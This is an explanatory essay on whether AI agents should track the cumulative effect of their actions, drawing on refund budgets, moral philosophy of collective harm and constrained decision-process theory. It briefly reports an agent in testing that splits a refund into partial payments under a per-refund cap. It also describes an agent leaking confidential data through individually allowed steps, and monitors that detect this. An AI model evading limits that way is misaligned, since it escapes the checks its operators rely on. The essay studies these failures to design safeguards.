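# Should an agent keep a running account of the cumulative effect of its own actions?

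## What is a running account of one's own actions, and what is it meant to catch?

A running account of one's own actions is a record, updated after each act, of the total effect of the acts so far. For example, nurses use a ward chart to add up the painkiller a patient has had that day, and people keep a running balance in a cheque book. The record is meant to catch cumulative harm, which is harm done by a series of acts that each look acceptable when judged alone. People have long faced the question of whether they need such a record or can avoid the harm some other way. It is now a practical question for AI systems too, because companies let them take long series of actions with little supervision.

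Suppose an online shop's AI assistant may grant refunds of up to $50 without asking anyone. It normally grants 40 a day, averaging $30 each, which costs the shop $1,200 a day, or $36,000 over thirty days. Then customers learn that complaining about late delivery always gets a refund, and requests rise to 400 a day. Each request is plausible and under $50, and the assistant grants them all. The shop now pays out $12,000 a day. If it has $90,000 a month for refunds, the money runs out on the eighth day. Over thirty days, the refunds total $360,000.

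A check on the size of each refund will pass the four-thousandth just as it passed the first. Suppose instead that the assistant adds each refund to a total and stops to ask a manager when the month's total reaches $45,000. The total stays below that limit in an ordinary month, but in the bad month the assistant reaches it on the fourth day, after 1,500 refunds, and stops. A budget is the amount of some harm that may still be done before the total reaches a fixed limit. Here, it is the dollar amount the assistant can still refund before it reaches $45,000.

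Something close to this has happened in testing. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a support agent with a cap of $500 per refund, facing a request for $1,200 that it should have passed to a human. The software blocked any refund above the cap, but in nine of 60 runs the agent paid a partial refund under it. Payments of $500, $500 and $200 would cover the whole request without any of them exceeding the cap. Instead of tracking a total, the paper suggests requiring the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorisation for a partial refund, so approvals are worth recording as well as sums.

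### Three ways that harmless steps make a harm

The refunds are a case of amounts that add up, and so are the bills in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which catalogues AI agents that overspent. Typically, an agent hits an error and keeps retrying, at a few cents per attempt, with nothing to stop it. Khan confirmed 63 such incidents across 21 open-source projects, the largest costing one user about $2,150. Because Khan searched projects where people had complained, the catalogue shows that the failure recurs but is weak evidence of how often. To catch this kind of harm, the record needs only one number, the total. In all 30 of Khan's test runs with a single agent, a four-line counter kept spending under the cap, no worse than the far more elaborate tool that the paper presents.

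The data an agent reads can add up just as money does. *FactGate* (2026) presents a gateway that sits between an agent and a database and counts how much the agent has already seen. In a small pilot of 36 runs on a ten-row table of expenses, the agent tended to count the rows and then list them all, whatever the task needed. Ordinary permissions, checked query by query, did not limit the total it read. When the gateway refused a query, the agent needed one more step, still answered correctly, and never saw the rows the task did not need.

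In other cases little happens until the total crosses a threshold. Imagine a forest that regrows 1,000 trees a year, and an office that issues felling permits for 50 trees each. Twenty permits a year leave the forest as it was, but the twenty-first, identical to the others, starts to shrink it. The clerk therefore needs to know how close the total is to the limit. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook for US federal agencies, makes such thresholds central to its method but concedes that finding them is often problematic. It adds that effects accumulate when a second disturbance arrives before the site has recovered from the first, so an all-time total would be the wrong record for the forest. *AESP* (2026), a set of spending rules for AI agents, applies the same idea to payments. It checks each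 payment against a per-payment limit and then against limits on rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals.

The hardest effects to record are those that come from a combination of actions and not from any one of them alone. Heated water and nutrients discharged into the same river can together cause an algal bloom that removes more oxygen than the sum of their separate effects. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) applies the same idea to information: US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association that the individual items do not. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step is allowed on its own, but together they leak confidential information.

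A running total can't catch that, because there is no quantity to add up. The record has to hold the parts, or at least a summary designed to detect the combination. Dhodapkar and Pishori use a summary with three entries: the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. This replaces a full history with 60 possible states. On 72 test runs, their monitor (a separate program or person that watches an agent's actions and can flag or stop them) caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step without seeing earlier ones caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. When it was also shown the three latest actions, it still caught only 57.9%.

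Those figures overstate how well the compact record works. The labels for "violation" came from much the same rules as the monitor's own entries, and those rules are based on which tool the agent used, not on what the email contained. By that standard, all 100 runs of the communication tasks counted as violations. The summary also leaves out the order of actions, so an agent that sends its email before opening the secret file ends up with the same highest sensitivity and the same most powerful tool as one that opens the file first.

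This is the general trade-off between a counter, which keeps only a total, and a log, which keeps the individual acts. A counter is small and quick to check, but it tracks only what its designer chose to count. With a log, the shop's manager could work out afterwards that most of the refunds went to one town, or cited one courier. But someone has to store and read the records of all those customers' dealings.

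### What an AI agent remembers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, also chooses actions. *History Anchors* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reads the history of its actions so far and picks the next tool (a database query, a refund, an email), and the surrounding software adds the result to the history for the next round.

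The model carries nothing from one session to the next. Training sets its internal parameters and ordinary use doesn't change them, so it computes each reply from the text in front of it. When the shop's assistant moves on to another customer, that text starts afresh and no longer includes the earlier refunds. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agent memory by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), calls this the episodic design and notes that it makes it convenient to argue that a system is safe, because if the current request is clean and the current actions are authorised, there is nothing further to check. Such an agent is called stateless between tasks, meaning that it judges only the present case. A stateful agent or monitor also uses what came before.

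Engineers can give an agent a record of its past actions in several ways, but none of them automatically provides a running account. One is the context window, which is the text the model can read at once. It holds the actions of the current task until they no longer fit, and then the software has to trim or summarise them. Even when everything fits, the window only lists the actions, and the model has to work out their cumulative effect.

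A memory store is a file or database outside the model, from which the software retrieves notes that look relevant. Retrieving notes by relevance is a poor way to keep a running total, because a search for notes about a late parcel may return only five of 1,500 similar refunds, and five refunds seem insignificant. Ding and colleagues also warn that condensing old notes can delete the exact identifier or date a later action depends on, even if the summary still scores well on tests of recall.

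Logs kept by the surrounding software can be complete, but they help the agent only if something reads them back before the agent acts. Research has mostly focused on other problems. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing how an agent used it, and 27 with undoing its effects. Ding and colleagues searched hard for work on auditing and undoing, so the imbalance is probably not due to where they looked.

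An agent's history can also cause harm. It may contain bad actions by an earlier, faultier system or an attacker, and *History Anchors* studies whether a model that reads them will go on to act similarly.

### Whose acts go into the sum

How much memory a running account needs depends on which actions it covers. The narrowest account covers one agent's actions in one task, such as retrying a failing call all night. For that, the context window or a counter that lasts only for the session can be enough.

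A wider sum covers one agent's acts across tasks and users. The refunds are an example, because each customer gets a new conversation and no single conversation looks alarming. The total has to persist between sessions. Keeping it often also requires linkage, the knowledge that several acts or requests belong to the same person or purpose. The shop can total its refunds without knowing who received them, but it needs linkage to notice one customer returning under eight names.

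An even wider total covers many copies of the same agent. Suppose the shop runs twenty copies of its assistant, each handling 20 of the 400 daily refunds and keeping an accurate count. Each copy pays out $600 a day, or $18,000 a month, which is well under the $45,000 limit, but the shop still loses $360,000 a month. Human organisations have this problem too, but twenty clerks at least have chances to talk to each other about the refunds they are giving.

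The obvious fix is to give the copies one shared counter, but this is easy to get wrong. If $100 remains and two copies check the balance at the same moment, both see $100, and each may spend $80. Khan reproduced this fault with several helper agents drawing on one budget. They overspent in all 30 runs, but in none when the counter made each helper wait its turn. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, avoids a shared counter by making an agent that hands work to another give up part of its own allowance, so they can't both spend the same dollar. However, an early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own allowance when handing over work.

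Environmental law went further than any of these by counting everyone's actions. The US regulations that the 1997 handbook explains covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions" by any agency or person, in a passage that the Bureau of Land Management quotes in one of its assessments. This is sensible for a river, because the harm to fish from warmer water doesn't depend on who warmed it. An agent with perfect records of its own conduct can therefore still miss the harm it is contributing to.

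### When nobody notices the parts

Sometimes the steps are deliberately small. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Sum-threshold attacks* (posted as TsviBT, 2023) names this pattern and gives an example. Alice sends Bob a list of 100 numbers, each blurred by a little random noise, and a messenger wants to inflate their sum. Bob would notice if the messenger added 100 to the first number. Adding 1 to each number raises the sum by the same amount, but Bob can attribute each change to noise. The attack's effect depends on the sum, while the victim notices a part only if it is large enough on its own. The threshold in the name applies to each part, whereas in the forest example it was a limit on the total. *Thresholding* (Sabien, 2024) describes a social version, in which someone does something objectionable but technically defensible, waits for the fuss to die down, and does it again.

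Readers of Benson-Tilsen's essay pointed out that there was already a phrase for this, "salami slicing." It comes from Hungarian politics of the 1940s, when the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi described removing his opponents slice by slice, and people also use it for frauds that skim tiny sums from many accounts. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the match was close but thought the metaphor too narrow, because it suggests someone cutting up one definite thing. Another reader, who works in auditing, gave the example of auditors, who must judge whether errors in a company's books matter in aggregate, even if no single error does.

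A commenter called Dagon raised a more serious objection, arguing that people always notice some visible effect, however hard it may be to sort out the causes. Dagon said that the frog in the slowly heating pot jumps out. Benson-Tilsen replied with two examples. Victims of verbal abuse often cannot describe it even to themselves, and when an attack swamps a website with requests, the owner knows it is happening but cannot show that any particular visitor is part of it. Dagon then withdrew the claim that such cases are not real, and distinguished noticing a harm from fixing it and from assigning blame.

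That distinction seems to be the useful part of the exchange. The shop's owner will certainly notice an empty bank account, but with a counter the owner discovers the problem on the fourth day instead of the eighth, and a log helps to find out which refunds to stop. People also don't reliably look at totals, even when the rules tell them to. The Council on Environmental Quality reports that McCold and Holman checked 89 US environmental assessments from 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions.

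### The possible answers

One view is that an agent should keep the account itself, since it alone is present at every act. Another is that it needs no memory, because the total is already recorded in the world. The assistant could look up the month's refunds in the shop's books before each decision and then follow a good policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. Tighter limits on single acts might also work. With a cap of $5, 400 refunds a day would cost at most $60,000 a month, but the assistant couldn't fully refund a customer for a broken $40 kettle.

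Others would agree that somebody must keep the account but would give the task to a bank, a regulator or a monitor, because an agent that errs or cheats is likely to keep inaccurate records. One could also think that keeping an account does more harm than good, because limits set off false alarms and a log of everything an agent has done for people is also a file on those people. The right answer may well vary with the harm, since a count of refunds has almost no drawbacks, while a permanent record of every document an assistant has opened could threaten its users' privacy. All of these positions assume that individually harmless acts can add up to a harm, which some philosophers dispute.

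## Can a series of acts do harm if no single act does?

The best-known test of this question comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each victim starts the day in mild pain, and the torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can notice, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. If unnoticeable effects can't make an act wrong, then none of the torturers did anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd.

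One of these torturers could discover what he had done by adding up his day's work, but that wouldn't help in Parfit's next case, the Harmless Torturers. Each of them presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone noticeably worse off, even over the whole day. A perfect record of one torturer's own acts would list only one turn of the switch per victim.

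### Why the harmless torturers act wrongly

One explanation is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer then does a tiny harm to a thousand people, and the sum is as large as it was in the Bad Old Days. Parfit accepts this, and supports it with an argument about thirsty men and drops of water that applies equally well to switches. If pain never got worse unnoticed, the pain after each of the thousand turns would be no worse than the pain just before it. If "no worse than" carries over from one turn to the next, severe pain would then be no worse than mild pain. Parfit avoids this conclusion by rejecting the assumption that people always notice when their pain gets worse.

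Parfit's other explanation is that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. This argument doesn't depend on unnoticed pain. Suppose two gunmen shoot the same man at once, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to acquit them both. To keep bystanders out of the set, Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is the two gunmen.

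On this view, an agent has to know which set its act belongs to. Parfit's principle for the torturers covers people who know the facts and believe that enough others will act the same way. If we apply it to one torturer in the Bad Old Days, the "others" are his own earlier and later turns. His first turn of the morning belongs to the harmful set as much as his last, but he has no earlier turns on record when he makes it. He has to consider the 999 turns he plans to make next to see what is wrong with the first.

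### The self-torturer

People can also harm themselves this way, even with full information and a good reason for every step. In the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, first published in 1990, a man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Each week he may try out the settings freely, then must return to his current one and either stay there or move up one and receive $10,000. He can never move down.

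In the first week, setting 1 feels the same as setting 0 and pays $10,000, so he moves up. In the second week he faces the same comparison between settings 1 and 2, and moves up again. Every later week gives him the same reason to move up. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in agony, and he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. His preferences run in a circle, because he prefers each setting to the one below it, but the lowest to the highest. The standard theory of rational choice rules out circular preferences, but most people would share each of his.

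The self-torturer already has a perfect running account, because the dial shows how many steps he has taken. But he has no reason to stop at, say, 150 instead of 151. Quinn argued that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But when he gets there, one more step still pays $10,000 and still feels the same, so it is unclear why he shouldn't revise the plan. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) finds that answers that rely on sticking to a plan are incomplete. Any budget has a similar weakness. The refund that takes the shop's assistant past $45,000 is no worse than the one before it, and the assistant stops there only because someone chose that number.

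### Giving each act its expected share

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denies that harmless acts can add up to a harm. He defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. He argues that in every supposed example, at least some of the acts make a difference. People usually can't tell whether theirs is one of them, so he thinks they should take into account the chance that it is.

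Kagan's main example is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders a crate of 100 chickens for every 100 he sells. If customers buy 670 in a day, he orders six crates, and he would still have ordered six if any one customer had stayed at home. If they buy exactly 600, any one of them could have reduced the order to five by not buying. A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 100 chance that it is an exact multiple of 100, in which case their purchase adds 100 chickens to the order. The expected harm of a purchase is therefore 1/100 × 100, or the suffering of one chicken. Kagan assumes that this outweighs the pleasure of the meal, so the customer shouldn't buy.

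An act's expected share is different from an equal share of the total after the fact, which both Kagan and Parfit reject as a measure. In Parfit's example, four people can lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. A fifth joins them, although he could have saved ten other people elsewhere. If each of the five gets credit for 20 lives, the fifth seems to have done better than by saving ten, but his joining saved no one and the ten died. An expected share depends on what the act might change, and the fifth man knew that his joining would change nothing.

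If Kagan is right, an agent can avoid cumulative harm by judging each act correctly, without a record. Suppose a haulier saves $4 whenever her lorry takes an old bridge, and every hundredth crossing cracks a slab that costs $1,000 to replace. If she has no idea how many crossings there have been since the last repair, she should treat each one as costing 1/100 of $1,000, or $10. That is more than the $4 she saves, so she should always take the long way round, and the slab stays whole. If she had a count from the last repair, she could cross 99 times and save $396 without cracking the slab. The record would therefore save her money, but she doesn't need it to prevent the harm.

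Kagan accepts that knowing the count changes the verdict. He imagines a butcher who reorders chickens in crates of 25 and a customer who gets a phone call proving that 66 other people will buy chickens there that day. The customer's purchase would be the 67th, so it can't affect the order. Kagan concludes that, side effects aside, consequentialists have no objection to it.

### Nefsky's objection and Budolfson's

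Unlike a slab, which cracks at a definite moment, a victim's pain might increase without any such moment. Kagan replies that at least one step must feel different. The victim will say he is not in pain at setting 0 and that he is at setting 1,000, and his answer could never change if every setting felt exactly like the one before it. The difference may be slight. He might, for instance, report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Kagan adds that the victim might miss the difference when he compares two neighbouring settings but detect it when he compares each of them with setting 0. If so, anyone watching for gradual harm should compare the present with the starting point as well as with the previous step.

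Julia Nefsky's *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) replies to Kagan that some of these cases may have no trigger. In a lake that a village has overfished, there may be no one fish whose removal made the stock unhealthy, because "healthy" has no sharp boundary. Someone labelling paint samples that run from red to orange must change from "red" to "orange" somewhere, even if the samples on either side of the change look identical. The victim's change from "no" to "yes" might be like that, in which case it doesn't prove that any one turn of the switch hurt him.

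This objection seems stronger for pain than for fish. The point at which a fish stock stops being healthy may be vague, but each fish removed can still slightly reduce the number that will hatch next year, and that reduction is a harm whether or not we call the stock healthy. With pain, what matters is how it feels, and there may be no finer underlying quantity that matters in its own right.

According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky noted in a later survey that a single act in these cases has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very tiny difference. But small chances can matter when people take them often enough. Parfit's example is a nuclear engineer who ignores one-in-a-million risks. If each part of a reactor has that chance of failing disastrously on any given day, a thousand reactors with a thousand such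 parts each will average one disaster a day.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts for the sake of argument that thresholds exist but disputes how likely a single act is to cross one. He describes a man, Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. A purchase would cause one extra shirt on average only if it had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase. But a customer who knows the sales history can be nearly certain that sales won't come to exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as meat that goes out of date in a wholesaler's store. He concludes that the chance of making a difference depends much more on how far the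 total is from a threshold than on how many people are acting.

How well this applies to chickens is an empirical question, and defenders of the expected-share argument cite production data against him. His general point still holds, and it strengthens the case for keeping a record. The average share is the right estimate only for someone who knows nothing about the current total. The haulier who knows the slab is new can be sure her first crossing is safe. But if only she uses the bridge, each crossing uses up some of the buffer. If she loses count after 80 crossings and still thinks of the slab as new, she will feel just as safe on the hundredth. A T-shirt customer can mostly rely on the sales history because he is one of about 15,000, but an agent that performs the whole series itself has to keep its estimate up to date.

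### Projects that no single act decides

The idea of expected shares also suggests an answer to the puzzle of the self-torturer. If the pain at setting 1,000 outweighs the good of $10 million, and the harms of the thousand steps add up to the whole, then at least one step must do him more harm than $10,000 does him good. He should stop before the bad steps begin. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, find this hard to believe because it implies that a man who faced just one of those steps, with no others to follow, should turn down a large sum to avoid a difference he can't feel.

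Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman start from what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. Someone writing a book has to spend many afternoons on it, but no single afternoon is necessary. On any given afternoon, the writer could read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, though someone who always did so would never finish. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast this with buying milk on a walk home that passes seven shops. Someone who has walked past six of them must stop at the seventh, but the writer never reaches a point where they must work on the book.

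They conclude that a vague project requires a person to do enough over the whole period and gives them many permissions along the way. The writer may work on a given afternoon, even though reading would be more pleasant and taking the afternoon off wouldn't stop the book from being finished. The self-torturer's project is a life relatively free of pain. He must stop before the pain ruins it, and he may turn down the money at any of a wide range of settings, even though one more step would do no harm. If he goes all the way to 1,000, his conduct as a whole is irrational even if no single choice was.

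Luke Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that this argument rests on the puzzle of the heap, or sorites. Adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, but adding enough grains does. That puzzle arises for almost any vague word, so Elson doubts that it is a reason to rewrite the theory of rational choice. White also finds the appeal to vague projects incomplete. The practical advice still holds despite these objections, because even someone who thinks the word "painful" is the real problem has to stop somewhere.

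If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a rough record may be enough. The writer needs to check every few weeks how the book is going, and gains little from counting the minutes worked. But the haulier needs an exact count, because the difference between 99 crossings and 100 is $1,000.

### Does the past matter in itself?

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer. He gets the same offers, but each time he has forgotten the earlier ones, thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury, and expects no further offers. He seems reasonable at every step, even if he ends up in agony, while an ordinary self-torturer who ends up in agony seems foolish. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why it should matter how someone reached a setting when the pain and the money on offer are the same either way.

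However, the amnesiac also doesn't know what is causing his pain or whether the offers will continue. If a label on the device told him that it was the cause and that the offers would continue for as long as he accepted them, he could stop as sensibly as anyone else, even though he couldn't recall any earlier week. The free trials would let him feel setting 0 and compare it with his present state. This suggests that his memories would have been useful only as evidence about the present and the future.

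Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe Barry, who has chronic back pain as bad as one of the device's higher settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen it by an amount he can't feel. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he may accept, and perhaps should, even if a self-torturer in equal pain ought already to have stopped. Unlike the self-torturer, Barry didn't bring the pain on himself and will get no second offer. The lack of a second offer seems to be the important difference. If the researchers planned to return every week for years, Barry would need a stopping point too, and a self-torturer who learned that the next offer was the last would be in much the same position as Barry.

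Independent risks are a harder case. Suppose, as Tenenbaum and Raffman do, that each cigarette has its own small chance of starting a cancer. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 cigarettes together carry a 63% risk, but the next cigarette is exactly as dangerous as the first. A smoker who wants to keep her lifetime risk below 1% can smoke 100, and she has to count them to stick to that limit. If the past ever matters in itself, it does here. But the count may matter only because she has chosen one rule for all similar cases and can't follow it without knowing how many she has smoked.

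Parfit's Single Torturer case raises the same question from the victims' side. One morning, only one torturer comes to work. Through natural causes, the victims are already in about as much pain as 500 turns of the switch would produce. He presses the button once, knowing that nobody will notice any difference. Parfit is inclined to think that he acts wrongly but knows many people who disagree, which is partly why he prefers to explain the original case by what the torturers do together. Those who excuse the Single Torturer must think it matters where the first 500 turns' worth of pain came from. The source doesn't change how much the victims suffer, but it clearly matters for blame and compensation, since someone who had made those 500 turns himself would be responsible for far more of the pain.

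For avoiding further harm, past acts seem to matter mainly as evidence, and sometimes they are poor evidence. The Single Torturer's own count is one when the victims' pain has reached the level of 501 turns. The haulier's count leaves out any damage from frost or other people's lorries. If the damage shows, she will learn more by inspecting the slab than by remembering her own crossings perfectly, and there is a theorem about when the present state can replace memory.

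## When does an agent have to remember what it has already done?

Mathematicians usually study this question with a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes one choice after another. The model lists the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the chance that each action leads to any given state, and the reward for each step. Its key assumption is that the future depends only on the present state and what the agent does from now on. In backgammon, for example, someone who takes over a game halfway through can play it as well as someone who saw every earlier move, because the board shows everything that matters.

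A memoryless policy chooses actions based only on the present state. When an agent only wants as much reward as possible on average, the best memoryless policy does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. Two histories that end in the same state leave the agent with the same options and prospects, so whatever is best after one is best after the other. This remains true if the agent subtracts a fixed penalty from its reward for each unit of harm. Kagan's customer, who counts the suffering of one chicken against every purchase, therefore does not need to keep a tally.

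A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on the total damage an agent may do over a run, meaning a complete series of actions from start to finish. Each step does some amount of damage as well as earning a reward. Whether the agent needs a memory depends on whether the total damage must stay within the limit in every run or only on average across all possible runs.

### A limit on the average total

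For averages, a memoryless policy can do as well as any other, provided it may choose its actions at random. This standard result is a theorem in Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) restates it for agents that know all the probabilities and costs exactly, when these don't change over time. Dufour and Piunovskiy, in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2013), proved a version that also covers steps that reduce the total, under some technical conditions.

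*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) has a small example that helps explain why this works. An agent can go left or right. Going left earns one point, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it started. Going right earns nothing and ends the run. Suppose the damage limit is 3. An agent that counts will go left three times and then right, so three of its four choices are "left". A memoryless agent can match that proportion by going left with probability 3/4 every time. It then goes left an average of (3/4) ÷ (1/4) = 3 times before going right, so on average it earns as much and does as much damage as the agent that counts.

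The general proof uses the same idea. Any policy, however it uses the past, takes each action in each state with some average frequency. A memoryless policy that picks actions in the same proportions in each state will visit each state as often as the original policy does. Average reward and damage depend only on these frequencies, so they are the same for both policies.

Sometimes only the average matters. If 10,000 of these memoryless agents work independently and all their damage falls on one large pool, the total will usually be within about 700 of its average, 30,000. But the agents are no longer independent if something pushes them all the same way at once, as the news about late deliveries did at the shop, and the total can then end up far from its average.

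### A limit that must hold in every run

For a single run, the average is a poor guide. A quarter of the time, the memoryless agent goes right immediately and earns nothing. It exceeds the limit whenever it goes left four times in a row, which has a probability of (3/4)⁴ = 81/256, or about 32%. In nearly 6% of runs it does at least ten units of damage. Making it more cautious reduces the violations, but the reward falls quickly too:

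| Policy | Average points | Runs that exceed the limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Go left with probability 3/4 | 3 | 32% |
| Go left with probability 1/2 | 1 | 6% |
| Go left with probability 3/10 | 0.43 | 0.8% |
| Go left three times, then right | 3 | None |

This is most of the proof that Castellano and colleagues give. If a memoryless agent goes left with any probability p above zero, it goes left four times in a row with probability p⁴, which is also above zero. The only memoryless policy that never breaks the limit is therefore to go right at once and earn nothing. The same argument works for any limit, so when a limit has to hold in every run, memoryless policies can be worse than policies that remember.

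In this example, a clock would work as well as a counter, because every left turn does one unit of damage. Suppose that a left turn does damage only 60% of the time, a variation that Castellano and colleagues also consider. An agent with only a clock must still stop after three left turns, in case they all did damage. An agent that counts the damage can continue until the third unit occurs, which takes five left turns on average. An agent that can observe the damage should therefore count it rather than its actions.

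McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward by not keeping a running total of its damage, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Suppose the limit on total damage is 1 unit, and the first step does either 0 or 1 unit with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The second step offers $1 million for doing one more unit of damage. An agent that remembers the first result can take the money whenever that step did no damage, which is half the time. An agent that has forgotten the result can never safely take it, even if it knows that it is on the second step.

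### Why one number is enough

Castellano and colleagues solve the problem by giving the agent one extra number, the remaining budget K. It begins at the limit, and after each step the agent subtracts the damage D that the step did, which in their model is 0 or 1:

K(t+1) = K(t) − D(t+1)

With a limit of 3, K falls from 3 to 0 as the agent goes left three times, and then the agent goes right. The rule "go left if K is above zero, otherwise go right" depends only on what the agent sees at present, but that now includes K.

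To prove that no other memory would help, Castellano and colleagues treat each combination of state and budget as a state in a new decision process, where the agent fails if it does damage when K is already 0. Because the number of failures can't be negative, its average is zero exactly when the agent keeps to the original limit in every run. This turns the every-run limit into a limit on an average, for which a memoryless policy is good enough. An agent that sees only its state and K can therefore earn as much as one that keeps a complete log.

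Informally, K is enough because the order and causes of past damage don't affect what the agent may still do. If two histories lead to the same state with the same budget, the same futures are safe. With a limit of 3, K has four possible values and fits in two bits, while a list of past actions would keep growing as the agent worked.

Keeping a count makes the problem larger. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) describes a ten-step task with a limit of 5, in which adding the total to what the agent sees raises the number of states from 2 to 20. The paper caps the count just above the limit, because the agent should behave the same way however far over it has gone.

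### Which actions the budget permits

An agent that allows any action whose damage is no more than K can get trapped. Suppose the haulier may cross at most three weak bridges this year and has crossed two. She reaches a turning into a valley, and the only way out is over two more weak bridges. The turning itself does no damage, so the check would approve it, but once in the valley she must either break the limit or stay there.

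Castellano and colleagues avoid this by calculating a minimal budget for each action in each state. This is the smallest K with which the agent can take the action and still be certain of finishing within the limit. It obeys the following rule:

minimal budget of an action = the largest value, over all possible results, of (damage done + minimal budget of the best next action)

The second bridge needs a budget of 1, the first needs 1 + 1 = 2, and the turning needs 0 + 2 = 2. The haulier has 1 left, so she must drive past the turning. In general, a policy never breaks the limit if and only if it avoids every action whose minimal budget is above K. A computer can find the minimal budgets by setting them all to zero and applying the rule repeatedly until they stop changing.

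The rule depends only on whether a result is possible, however unlikely, so the minimal budgets are fairly easy to learn. With ten states, two actions and no possible result rarer than 1 in 100, Castellano and colleagues' formula requires about 900 trials of each action in each state for 95% confidence. But if some results are as rare as one in a million, it requires about nine million.

The same strictness can also make the limit impossible to keep. If every action, including doing nothing, has some chance of doing damage and the run can last indefinitely, the agent can't guarantee that it will stay within any finite budget. Someone running a delivery fleet can't promise never to have more than three accidents. They have to accept either a limit on the average or a small chance of exceeding the limit, and a count is still useful for the second option.

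### Budgets for harms of different sizes

Most harms come in amounts and not in single units. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, let each step have any cost l that isn't negative. They also use a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count for less. Instead of shrinking each new cost, they enlarge what is left of the budget, z, which starts at the limit d:

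z(0) = d, and z(t+1) = (z(t) − l(t)) / γ

Their method applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. The program's state includes z, and any step with z below zero receives an infinite penalty. In practice they use a large finite penalty, so the trained policy only approximates the guarantee. The method changes only the training environment, so it works with many existing learning programs. A policy trained with one budget can also often work with a different one.

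A discounted limit on damage is reasonable for a forest that regrows, but it allows an unlimited total of permanent harm. Suppose the limit is 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that does 2 units of damage at every step exceeds the limit on the seventh step. An agent that does 1 unit per step has (10 − 1) / 0.9 = 10 left after the first step, the same as it started with, so it can continue forever.

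When costs are never negative, the total never falls, so if the final total is within the limit, the total was within it at every step. This isn't always true if some steps reduce the total. McMahan and Zhu give the example of fuel, where refuelling has a negative cost. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach the next petrol station, where it would take on 40. The plan's net use is only 20 litres, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the station. McMahan and Zhu therefore study limits that must hold at every step, and prove that an agent again needs to remember only the total so far.

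### Keeping the count is easier than spending it well

Although the account is a single number, finding the best way to use the budget can be very hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this by showing that the problem includes the knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose the most valuable set of objects that a bag can hold. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 and meets three opportunities in turn. The first uses 6 and earns 7, and the other two each use 5 and earn 5. The best plan is to refuse the first, even though it fits the budget and earns more than either of the others, and take the other two.

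The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With two or more limits, even finding a policy that stays within them all is NP-hard, which means at least as difficult.

These results concern the worst case, which most practical accounts avoid because they use round numbers. If the shop records refunds in whole dollars, the total has only 45,001 possible values from zero to its $45,000 limit, and a computer can plan for each one. McMahan and Zhu also show that planning is much faster if the total may slightly exceed the budget. Their exact method took about a minute on a 15-step problem, while their approximate method, which allows this excess, solved a 100-step problem in two seconds.

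The approximate version saves time by rounding each cost down, so its errors add up as the harm does. An account that ignored the cents in each of 1,500 refunds could be up to $1,485 too low. Lowering the working limit by that amount corrects for the error, but the agent may then have to refuse some refunds it could have afforded.

### From what is left to the next act

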